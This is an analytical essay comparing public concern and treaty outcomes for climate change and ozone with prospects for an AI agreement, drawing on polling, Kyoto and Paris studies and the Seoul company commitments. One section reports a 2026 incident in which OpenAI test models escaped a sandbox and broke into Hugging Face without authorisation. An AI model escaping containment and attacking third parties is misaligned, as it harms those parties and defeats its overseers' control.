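Party politics probably explains much of the difference. According to Gallup, an average of 49 per cent of Democrats worried a great deal about climate change between 2009 and 2016, and 69 per cent since then. Among independents, the average rose from 29 to 45 per cent. Among Republicans, it fell from 15 to 11 per cent, and only 6 per cent worry a great deal this year. Democrats are less likely to lose interest in climate change once concern about it is part of their political identity.

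British opinion in 2021 and 2022 looks much more like Downs's cycle, so his theory may describe the priority people give climate change better than how much they worry about it. The theory is also loose, because Downs did not say how long each stage should last, and almost any series that rises and then falls can seem to confirm it.

His last stage may be the most useful part for negotiators. In the United States, governments have tended to create and reorganise agencies during or just after peaks in public concern. Britain's Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously in November 2008, during a financial crisis, because of promises the parties had made when concern was higher. The law and the expert committee it set up outlasted several governments that cared less about climate change.

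### What party leaders and recessions do

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, investigated what caused the swings in public concern. They combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of concern. They compared this index with extreme weather, the supply of scientific information, media coverage, campaigning by both sides, and "elite cues", meaning signals from politicians about what their supporters should think.

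Elite cues and the state of the economy had the largest effects on public concern. Media coverage mattered too, but it mostly followed politicians and the economy. Publishing more science made very little difference, and Brulle and colleagues detected no effect from extreme weather. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, they concluded that campaigns that only educate the public are unlikely to raise concern much.

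Nine years of quarterly data give only 36 observations, a small number for separating the effects of so many causes. The main events of the period (Gore's film, the financial crisis and the Republican Party's turn against climate bills) also all happened within about four years.

Polls from a longer period support the finding about politicians. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party loyalty predicted environmental concern increasingly well. The parties' supporters moved apart only as they learned about the issue and recognised their leaders' positions on it. In 2001, 72 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans told Gallup that human pollution was the main cause of warming. This year the figures were 90 and 28 per cent, widening the gap from 20 points to 62.

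This weakens the hope that knowledge leads to agreement, because people who know more about a political issue also know better which position their side expects them to take.

Between 2007 and 2010, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about climate change fell from 41 to 28 per cent, according to figures collected by The Journalist's Resource, while unemployment rose from about 5 to nearly 10 per cent. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal (2012) examined more than thirty years of polls and concluded that economic insecurity was the most likely cause of the decline in concern. They found less support for explanations based on party politics, the media or the weather. They also found a similar pattern in Europe, where party leaders had not split over the science in the same way.

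The pandemic recession had a different effect. American unemployment briefly passed 14 per cent in 2020, but the share of Americans worried about climate was still above 40 per cent the following year. This doesn't refute the theory that recessions reduce concern about climate, because the recession was short and the government replaced much of the lost income. But recessions seem to reduce concern less when it already divides along party lines.

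### Why worse weather has changed so little

If experience of harm raised concern, people should have been more concerned after hot weather. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin (2012) compared answers to American surveys with the local weather in the days before each interview. For about every 3°F (1.7°C) that the temperature was above normal, people were one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of warming, though the effect did not last long.

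Because nobody chooses the weather, this is fairly strong evidence of cause and effect, but the effect is tiny. At the rate Egan and Mullin found, the warming of about 1.4°C since the nineteenth century would raise belief by less than one percentage point, though they measured temporary warm spells rather than a permanent change. Peter Howe and colleagues (2019) reviewed more than seventy studies of weather and climate opinion and found mixed results, with mostly small effects where there were any.

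Gallup's own figures offer slightly more support for a link between warm winters and worry about global warming. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, when most Americans said the winter had been unusually warm, the share who worried a great deal was at least five points higher than a year earlier. But sampling error alone can produce a difference of about five points between two polls of 1,000 people, and the 2017 poll took place weeks after Donald Trump became president and began to reverse climate policy.

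Slow warming might never cause much alarm, because people can get used to it and may even find it pleasant. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) found that Twitter users stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years of them, and seemed to judge what was normal by the previous two to eight years. Egan and Mullin (2016) calculated that 80 per cent of Americans lived in counties where the weather had become more pleasant over four decades, because winters had warmed more than summers.

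People get used to technology as well as to changes in the weather, so each new AI model could alarm the public less than the last if nothing terrible had followed the earlier ones. Public concern about AI might still develop differently, because a cyberattack is more sudden than a mild winter.

### What people think others would do

Concern may also have less effect than it could because people underestimate how widely others share it. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine per cent said yes, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. But when asked how many of their compatriots would contribute, they guessed 43 per cent on average. People underestimated the true figure in every country.

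Underestimating others' willingness to contribute matters because many people will contribute only if they expect others to. Andre and colleagues found that people who thought others were willing were more willing themselves, so correcting the mistake might increase support at almost no cost. Americans are also becoming less hopeful about other countries. In a Pew Research Center poll, 62 per cent said countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, up nine points from four years earlier (Insurance Journal, *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change*, 2026).

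But telling an interviewer that you would pay is easier than paying. Voters in Washington, a reliably Democratic state, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 by 59 per cent to 41 and a carbon fee in 2018 by 57 to 43. In a 2023 poll by the University of Chicago and AP-NORC, only 38 per cent of Americans were willing to pay an extra $1 a month on their energy bills to combat climate change. People who guess that their neighbours are not very willing to pay may be judging by how those neighbours vote.

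### Whether commitments followed concern

The table shows some of the main decisions beside the polls. The American figures for 2001 and earlier, and for 2009 and 2015, are approximate.

| Decision | Concern at the time |
| --- | --- |
| Climate convention, 1992 | About a third of Americans worried a great deal in 1991. The British peak was three years past |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Under 30% of Americans worried a great deal |
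| US rejection of Kyoto, 2001 | About a third, down from 40% the year before |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | About a third of Americans, and falling. Australian concern was falling too |
| Australian carbon price, 2012 | 36% of Australians wanted costly action, the lowest in the series |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | About a third of Americans worried a great deal |
| British net-zero law, 2019 | Rising quickly |
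| US Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Climate was the least important issue in Gallup's election poll |
| Repeal of much of that act, 2025 | At least 40% of Americans worried a great deal |

Climate commitments did not simply follow public concern. In the most extreme example, Australia's government introduced a carbon price when support for costly action was at its lowest, because the Labor Party had lost its majority in 2010 and needed the Greens to stay in office. Another government repealed the price in 2014, when concern was recovering. In the United States, Congress passed the largest climate law in the country's history a few months after voters had ranked climate change 24th among their concerns. The law mostly offered subsidies instead of taxes, and Democrats named it the Inflation Reduction Act, after a problem voters did care about.

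The net-zero pledges are the best evidence that public concern changed climate policy. In 2019 millions of people joined school strikes, protesters blocked roads in London, and concern about climate rose quickly in European polls. Britain made net zero by 2050 a legal duty that June, and EU leaders endorsed the same goal in December. Brilé Anderson, Tobias Böhmelt and Hugh Ward (2017) had already found that European governments tended to adopt more renewable energy policies after the public began to give the environment higher priority.

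But China, whose leaders don't face elections, also announced a net-zero target in 2020. Solar power had become about 90 per cent cheaper in a decade, so such a target was cheaper to meet than it would have been in 2009. And a target for 2050 leaves most of the work to later politicians.

Timing may explain some of the mismatch. Governments often start talks when concern is high and finish them when it has fallen. The Bali meeting of 2007 came near a peak, but by the Copenhagen deadline the economy was in recession. The alarm of 1988 and 1989 led to a convention in 1992. A treaty takes two to five years to negotiate, about as long as concern takes to fade, so negotiators who start drafting at the peak will probably finish after concern has faded. This is a reason to write proposals before concern rises, as both supporters of early talks and sceptics like Leicht recommend.

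Public concern seems to have helped governments that already wanted to act on climate, though they sometimes acted without it. It also made climate policy harder to drop in Europe, but it was rarely enough to make an unwilling government act.

### Worry about AI has grown faster

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and has barely changed since. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts it at about half, with concern rising among young adults.

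A rise of 15 points in two years is faster than anything in Gallup's climate series, in which worry has risen nine points in 37 years. The comparison somewhat overstates how much faster concern about AI has grown, because Gallup's first climate poll came after the alarm of 1988 and so missed the steepest part of the rise in climate concern. Worry about AI has not risen steadily. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent this year, according to Gallup (2026). Anger about AI, however, seems to be growing. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who are angry about it rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026.

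By some measures, public concern about AI has already caught up with concern about climate change. In March 2026, 46 per cent of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental effects of AI data centres and 44 per cent about climate change, a difference within the margin of error (UPI, 2026). Worry about data centres hardly existed three years ago, whereas worry about climate change is nearly forty years old.

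Support for restraint on AI is broad. In a late-September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

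These questions did not mention any cost to respondents. Climate policy was also popular in polls that left out such costs.

AI ranks much lower when people compare it with other issues. In an AP-NORC poll before the November elections, 85 per cent of adults named the economy as one of the most important issues for their vote, 64 per cent the war with Iran and 35 per cent AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). People could choose as many issues as they liked, so 35 per cent is a generous figure. Even so, AI now ranks about as high as climate, though it has had only four years of public attention and climate has had almost four decades.

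Politicians may not have noticed the public's concern about AI. In a survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), published in the spring, only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff thought AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues. They may be making the same mistake that Andre and colleagues found. But they could pick only three issues, which left little room for anything besides prices, the economy and health care.

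### Whether AI will divide the parties too

The climate evidence suggests that what party leaders say about AI is worth watching, though they have not yet divided the public very much. In Labow's figures, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. This 22-point gap is close to the 20-point gap over the cause of warming in 2001, which later tripled. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue so far. Twenty-three per cent of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trust the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trust neither.

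The gap between the parties may be growing. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 77 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, a gap of only nine points. YouGov and AP-NORC use different methods, which could explain some or all of the change. But President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain, and the history of climate opinion suggests that Republican voters will gradually move towards his position.

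In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten American adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). An American president who wanted an agreement with China would currently find voters in both parties willing to listen, as a president in 2001 could have on climate.

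### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 there was an AI incident of roughly the kind that safety researchers had expected to change minds. OpenAI was testing models in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access. The models escaped onto the internet and used a previously unknown security flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this or knew about it for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

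Industry reacted first. Within days, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia then led dozens of companies in founding an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. One company's closed models had caused the breach, but the argument was now about whether other companies could keep releasing open ones. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how people also played the event down by pointing out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' guardrails for the test.

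The OpenAI story stayed in the news longer than most climate disasters do, partly because new details kept emerging. In September OpenAI disclosed that it had notified dozens of third parties about possible harm from its models' actions, and that some of the websites involved belonged to governments and universities. *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026), a hostile account by a long-standing critic, accused the company of delaying at every step. By then even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

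The effect on public opinion is harder to find. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 per cent said more harm, about the same as in March, although the break-in had happened between the two polls. But a break-in at a software company hardly affects daily life, so fear of rogue AI could have grown without changing the answers. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) does point to a rise in concern. It found in September that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

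Nobody died in the break-in, and few voters had heard of Hugging Face, so it is a weak test of how the public would react to a real disaster. But it suggests that a warning that impresses specialists may have little effect on other people.

### What people fear, and what they voted on

Whether any of this concern would help a treaty depends on what people are worried about. A treaty on advanced AI would mainly deal with loss of control, weapons and the race between states. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64 per cent of people named job loss as a concern and 27 per cent named rogue AI, which came last. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology will make their job obsolete rose by seven points in a year, to 27 per cent.

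People can worry more about AI's effect on electricity than about its effect on jobs. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) describes a poll in which 29 per cent said their biggest concern as AI improved was higher electricity costs, 24 per cent said blackouts and 21 per cent said job losses.

These results are compatible with the eight in ten who want AI kept under human control, because people can worry about an issue without ranking it first. When asked to choose, most pick something closer to their daily lives. Misuse may be a better subject for negotiators than loss of control, because the public is more concerned about it and governments have signed treaties about weapons before. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI doing so.

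When Americans had a chance to vote on AI on 3 November 2026, the measures were about data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The results were in line with earlier polling. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby, 48 per cent of them strongly.

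Washington State voters rejected carbon taxes even though they said they cared about the climate, whereas the voters who turned out to restrict AI ranked it well below the cost of living. The obvious explanation is that both groups voted for cheaper energy, since a carbon tax would have raised their bills and a data centre might have too.

The votes could still affect advanced AI, because large models need large data centres. If enough places refuse them, computing power will cost more and developers may have to slow down. But a company that cannot build in one county can usually build in another, or abroad, and moving a data centre does not make the models trained there safer. The campaigns may matter more as practice in organising. They have brought together people from both parties who can win elections, which most advocates of AI safety have not managed to do. This is at least the beginning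 of the movement Krznaric thinks a crisis needs.

These voters may not follow the advocates any further. A government could satisfy many of them by making data centres pay for their own power stations and use less water, and they would then have little reason to ask for negotiations with China.

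## Whether weak early agreements grew stronger

Most people who want early talks on AI accept that the first agreement will be weak and expect governments to tighten it later. Sceptics suspect that a weak agreement mainly lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem. The Kyoto and Paris agreements have both run long enough to test these views, and the ozone treaties turned out very differently from either.

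### Why every country complied with Kyoto

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, used final emissions data for 2008 to 2012 and found that all 36 countries that had fully taken part formally met their targets. Nine of them, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted more than their limits and covered the excess with credits, many of them from abroad. The excess was about 1 per cent of the emissions that Kyoto capped. Together, the 36 countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year.

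Most of this surplus came from the collapse of the Soviet economy. Kyoto measured cuts from 1990, and Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels. Their factories had been closing since 1991, so they held far more permits than they needed. Critics called the excess "hot air", and Shishlov and colleagues put it at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. According to Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?*, members' emissions were already 11.2 per cent below 1990 levels by 1994, three years before negotiators in Kyoto asked for a cut of about 5 per cent.

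The absence of the United States and Canada also helped. If both had taken part, the surplus would have been about 1 billion tonnes a year smaller. Neither the hot air nor the missing countries made the difference between success and failure alone, but together they probably did. If one can simply add the estimates, the group would have missed its target by 0.8 billion tonnes a year:

2.4 − 2.2 − 1.0 = −0.8

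Compliance is therefore poor evidence that Kyoto changed emissions. Showing that it did requires an estimate of what the same countries would have emitted without it.

### Seven per cent, or nothing

Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, found that Kyoto had reduced emissions within the committed countries by about 7 per cent. As their 2011 working paper explains, they compared 40 countries' average emissions in 1997–2000 with those in 2004–07 to see whether emissions had grown less in countries with targets. Countries that ratified might already have been greener, so Aichele and Felbermayr predicted each country's commitment from whether it had joined the International Criminal Court. They assumed that governments that like international institutions tend to join both Kyoto and the court, and that the court itself has no effect on emissions.

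They also calculated each country's carbon footprint:

footprint = emissions at home + emissions from making imports − emissions from making exports

If a German builder switches from German to Chinese steel, Germany's own emissions fall but its carbon footprint, which counts imports, may not. This seems to have happened widely. The footprints of countries with Kyoto targets did not shrink, and their ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by 14 percentage points (17 in the working paper). Aichele and Felbermayr concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

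The dates make this conclusion less secure. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before most members ratified Kyoto, and Europeans would have bought more Chinese goods even without Kyoto. The data also stop in 2007, a year before any target applied, so they cover only what countries did in preparation.

Almer and Winkler think the 7 per cent is an illusion. Emissions in countries without targets had been rising faster since well before 1997, so a method that assumes the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend would count a divergence that was already under way as an effect of Kyoto. In their 2015 working paper, they instead compared each of 15 Western countries with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of places without targets. They chose the weights so that the twin matched the country's emissions and economy before the treaty. If the twin's emissions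 later stood at 100 and the country's at 96, the estimated effect would be a 4 per cent cut.

American states were the best material for the comparison groups, because they are rich, had similar trends and never had Kyoto targets. Almer and Winkler found that the Kyoto Protocol had no significant, lasting effect in any of the 15 countries, whether they dated it from its adoption, from each country's ratification or from late 2004, when Russia's ratification ensured that it would take effect. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), reports "very little evidence" of a reduction by the major emitters. The method detected the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland, so it can find large changes, but it could more easily miss a cut of a few per cent in a single country.

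Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method but estimated a single effect for the ratifying countries together. The paper also found emissions about 7 per cent lower than they would have been without the protocol. Pooling the countries makes a small effect easier to detect because chance fluctuations in different countries partly cancel out.

Kyoto probably cut its members' emissions by between zero and 7 per cent. Zero is hard to believe for Europe, because the EU set up its carbon market largely to meet its Kyoto target. Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimated in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2* that the market cut emissions by 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, almost half of what EU governments had promised under Kyoto. But even a 7 per cent cut is small. Kyoto's members emitted roughly 9 billion tonnes a year, so it comes to about 0.7 billion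 tonnes, less than the annual growth in world emissions at the time.

The Kyoto Protocol became stricter for the countries that stayed in it. They promised to cut emissions to 18 per cent below 1990 levels over 2013 to 2020, and averaged 22 per cent below, according to the UNFCCC's *Emission Reductions under the Kyoto Protocol Pave the Way for Increased Ambition* (2024). But these countries produced only about 15 per cent of the world's emissions, and governments ratified the new targets so slowly that they came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

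Winkler, who doubts that Kyoto reduced emissions, told Climate Foresight that it was still an important political step because it showed that governments could agree on targets and meet them. Kyoto's adaptation fund and carbon markets also became models for parts of the Paris Agreement, though that treaty has no binding targets.

### How Paris is supposed to tighten

The Paris negotiators expected the first pledges to be too weak, so they required countries to replace them every five years. Two years before new pledges are due, the parties hold a "global stocktake", in which they compare their collective progress with the treaty's goals. Each country should then take the result into account in its next pledge. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023.

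No one can reject a country's pledge for being weak. The stocktake covers the world as a whole, so a country can agree that everyone must do more without admitting that it is behind.

| Round | Who took part | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Nearly every country | First pledges, mostly for 2030 |
| 2020–21 | Most countries, many of them late because of the pandemic | UNEP estimated that the new pledges took 7.5% off expected emissions in 2030 |
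| 2025 | About two thirds of countries by October 2026 | First targets for 2035, but no G20 country strengthened its 2030 target |

The second round of pledges was the best evidence that the cycle worked. The EU raised its target for 2030 from a 40 per cent cut to 55 per cent, and many governments added net-zero targets. The third was disappointing. Carbon Brief reports that 95 per cent of countries missed the February 2025 deadline, and that only 13 countries, with less than 1 per cent of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets by that September. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, said nations had three chances to keep their Paris promises and "landed off target" each time (Inside Climate News, *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*).

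China's pledges tightened from round to round. In 2015 it promised only to emit less per unit of economic output and to have its emissions peak around 2030. In the second round it moved the peak to "before 2030", and in 2025 it promised for the first time to cut its total emissions, by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. This is a real change, since China had refused any limit at Copenhagen. The promise is also cautious, since UNEP thought China's emissions might peak in 2025, according to Carbon Brief.

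### Where warming is heading

UNEP's October 2026 report projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). The report calls a breach of 1.5°C unavoidable. Five more years of emissions at today's level would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C.

Projected warming was higher before Paris, but experts disagree about how much higher. UNEP says that policies in 2015 would have led to just below 4°C of warming. *Historical Progress*, by Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates countries' policies, gives 3.6°C. *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?*, an explainer from the Royal Statistical Society, describes work by a team led by the statistician Adrian Raftery, which expected much less warming in the first place.

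| Projected warming by 2100 | Around 2015 | Latest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UNEP, current policies | Just below 4°C | 2.8°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, current policies | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| Raftery's team, most likely path | 2.6°C | 2.4°C |

The rows are not directly comparable. UNEP estimates a two-in-three chance that warming will stay below its latest figure, so that figure is higher than a middle estimate. Raftery's team extended the trends of 1960 to 2015, and economies had been using carbon more efficiently for decades, so the team's baseline already included some progress. Whether the outlook improved by more than a degree or by 0.2°C depends mostly on what one thinks would have happened without new policies.

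The improvement has also stalled. NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* found that the 2035 pledges hardly altered the projection. UNEP's estimates fell by 0.3°C in 2025, but a third of that came from changes in method. In 2026 its estimate for pledges rose because of the American withdrawal and revised figures for past emissions. Another UNEP report, published about seven weeks before the October one, put warming under current policies at 2.6°C, according to Fortune (2026), so differences of 0.2°C shouldn't be given much weight.

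Even so, UNEP estimates that keeping every pledge would lower warming by only about 0.2°C compared with current policies, which suggests that most governments have promised little beyond what they are already doing. By that measure the agreement is shallow, since a deep agreement would make states do much more than they would have done anyway.

### How much credit Paris deserves

Raftery's team divided emissions into three factors:

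emissions = population × output per person × emissions per unit of output

Climate policy mainly affects the third factor, carbon intensity. It has fallen by 3.1 per cent a year since Paris, compared with 1.1 per cent before, according to University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (2025). Emissions rose anyway because world output grew faster. When carbon intensity falls at that rate, emissions rise whenever the world economy grows by more than about 3.2 per cent a year. Most encouragingly, the chance of warming by 3°C or more fell from 26 to 9 per cent.

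Raftery credits the Paris Agreement with changing the course of emissions, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the treaty's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in the same decade. Pielke (2025), in *Reassessing the World’s Climate Victories*, denies that the decline in carbon intensity accelerated. By his measure, carbon intensity fell by about 2 per cent a year in both the eight years before Paris and the eight years after. He and Raftery seem to measure output differently, since they also disagree about the recent rate, and the result depends heavily on the choice of starting year.

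Pielke also argues that the most alarming projections from before Paris were wrong. They assumed that people would burn ever more coal per head, which already looked unlikely. He is right that a treaty shouldn't get credit for preventing something that was never going to happen. But his objection applies best to claims about 4 or 5°C of warming, and it doesn't explain why people burned less coal than the modellers expected. Keywan Riahi led the 2011 study behind the worst-case scenario that climate modellers have now dropped. According to Denver7's *Climate scientists drop worst case warming scenario*, he gives some of the credit to a fall of almost 90 per cent in the cost of solar and wind power.

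Solar power is probably the largest single cause. ECIU's *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025) reports that the world installed 553 gigawatts of solar in 2024, more than 1,500 per cent above what the International Energy Agency had forecast in 2015. In 2023 the agency estimated that, compared with its expectations before Paris, solar would cut emissions in 2030 by about 3 billion tonnes, wind by about 2 billion and electric cars by about 1 billion.

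The Paris Agreement cannot have caused most of the fall in solar prices, because panels had already become around 80 per cent cheaper between 2008 and 2015. German subsidies created much of the early demand, and Chinese companies built the factories to meet it, with a lot of help from their government. China wanted an export industry and cleaner air at least as much as it wanted to limit warming. Germany's motives were closer to the aims of the climate treaties, but it passed its main solar law in 2000, before the Kyoto Protocol was in force.

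Paris may have persuaded companies and ministries that the market would keep growing, but no one has measured this well. *Has the Paris Agreement Shaped Emission Trends?* (2025) found no significant effect on emissions in 106 middle-income countries, but its model also implied that using more energy reduced emissions, so the result deserves little weight.

Barrett and his co-authors, writing in Project Syndicate after the Dubai conference, call the voluntary commitments mostly hollow. They worry that the yearly conferences use up the limited attention politicians and the public have for climate. This is the best argument that a weak agreement can replace action, but it is hard to find a country that did less because of the Paris Agreement. According to Carbon Brief, world emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. The agreement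 may deserve little credit for the slowdown, but there is no sign in these figures that it made matters worse.

### How the ozone treaties tightened

Governments first approached ozone depletion much as they later approached climate change. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were damaging the ozone layer. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

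| Agreement | What governments accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Vienna, 1985 | Research and exchange of information |
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s |
| London, 1990 | End them by 2000, with money for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End them in industrialised countries by 1996 |

The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), but seven years later governments had agreed to ban almost all of them. World production of CFCs fell from about a million tonnes a year in the 1980s to almost nothing by 2010.

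Only a few chemical companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont of the United States, made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had opposed regulation, but by the late 1980s it was developing substitutes and could expect to sell them. Consumers hardly noticed the change because refrigerators still kept food cold with a different gas.

The United States also had good reason to act whatever others did, so it had little incentive to free-ride. American officials estimated that the Montreal limits would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion over more than a century, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths. If it had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion.

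The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions made staying out less attractive to some countries as more joined. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year got ten extra years to comply. This rule was based on consumption instead of a fixed list of countries like Annex I of the UN climate convention. China and India held out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for the extra costs of switching, and both joined within two years. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion.

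The Montreal Protocol was also easier to tighten than the climate treaties. Once it covered a gas, the parties could bring forward the deadline for that gas by a two-thirds vote, and the change bound every member without new ratifications. In practice they have reached consensus, but a government that wanted to delay knew it could be outvoted.

It is also hard to tell how much the ozone treaties changed what countries did. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) pointed out that many countries had already cut CFCs by more than the Montreal Protocol required before its limits took effect, which suggests that some of them agreed to what they already planned to do. That seems a fair description of the original 1987 agreement, but it is less convincing for the later bans and for China and India, which had planned to expand production.

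Barrett and his co-authors propose copying the method one industry at a time. A treaty on aluminium, which causes about 2 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, could require members to use a cleaner smelting technology and to import the metal only from one another. The Kigali amendment on refrigerant gases already works in a similar way, and the US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

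| What helped with ozone | Does AI have it? |
| --- | --- |
| Few producers | Yes for the most capable models, and even more so for advanced chips |
| A substitute that does the same job | Only partly |
| Trade limits that make outsiders want to join | Possible with chips, but today's limits are aimed at China |
| Payments to poorer countries | Proposed, but no fund exists |
| Large gains from acting alone | Disputed |
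| A way to tighten without a new treaty | Proposed |

Of the conditions, AI best meets that of having few producers, but a treaty could not rely on that for long because a model, unlike a CFC plant, can be copied over the internet.

The lack of a substitute is the most serious gap. DuPont could give up CFCs and stay in the refrigerant business, but a company that stopped building more capable AI would be leaving the business its investors funded, unless safer systems turned out to be about as useful.

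Payments look more manageable. Sharing the benefits of AI, as in the "Chips for Peace" proposal, might be enough to bring in many countries that cannot build the most advanced models, but money would do little to persuade the United States or China.

A rule that lets parties tighten an agreement without renegotiating it is the easiest feature to copy, because negotiators only need to write it into the text. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose already lets safety institutes revise its threshold. But states accepted majority votes on CFCs when they had little to lose from being outvoted, and no great power is likely to let others vote on how far its AI programme may go.

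### What companies promised in Seoul

No AI treaty sets limits that governments could tighten. The closest equivalent is a set of company pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more signed later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In it, the company would state which severe risks it would test for, the threshold at which a risk would become intolerable, and what it would do to stay below that threshold. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. That last promise was strong, although each company chose its own thresholds, much as countries choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement.

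About a dozen of the 20 signatories published something by around the deadline, a far better record than governments had with their 2025 climate pledges. At the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, still counted only twelve that had done so. Zhipu and the other two Chinese signatories were not among them. Elon Musk's company xAI released a draft in time and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

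Some companies also acted on what they had written. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and stronger filters to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the safety details until weeks later, and 60 British politicians accused it of breaking its promise to be open about safety. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

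The frameworks became broader in some ways. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added the risk that models might manipulate people on a large scale, and extended its rules on models that might resist human control. But the promise to stop became weaker. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind had already written that its measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

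In February 2026, Anthropic made the largest retreat. Its 2023 policy, which predated the Seoul commitments and was a model for them, had committed the company not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures ready. The new version replaced this with a promise to consider delay if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised to publish regular risk reports and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

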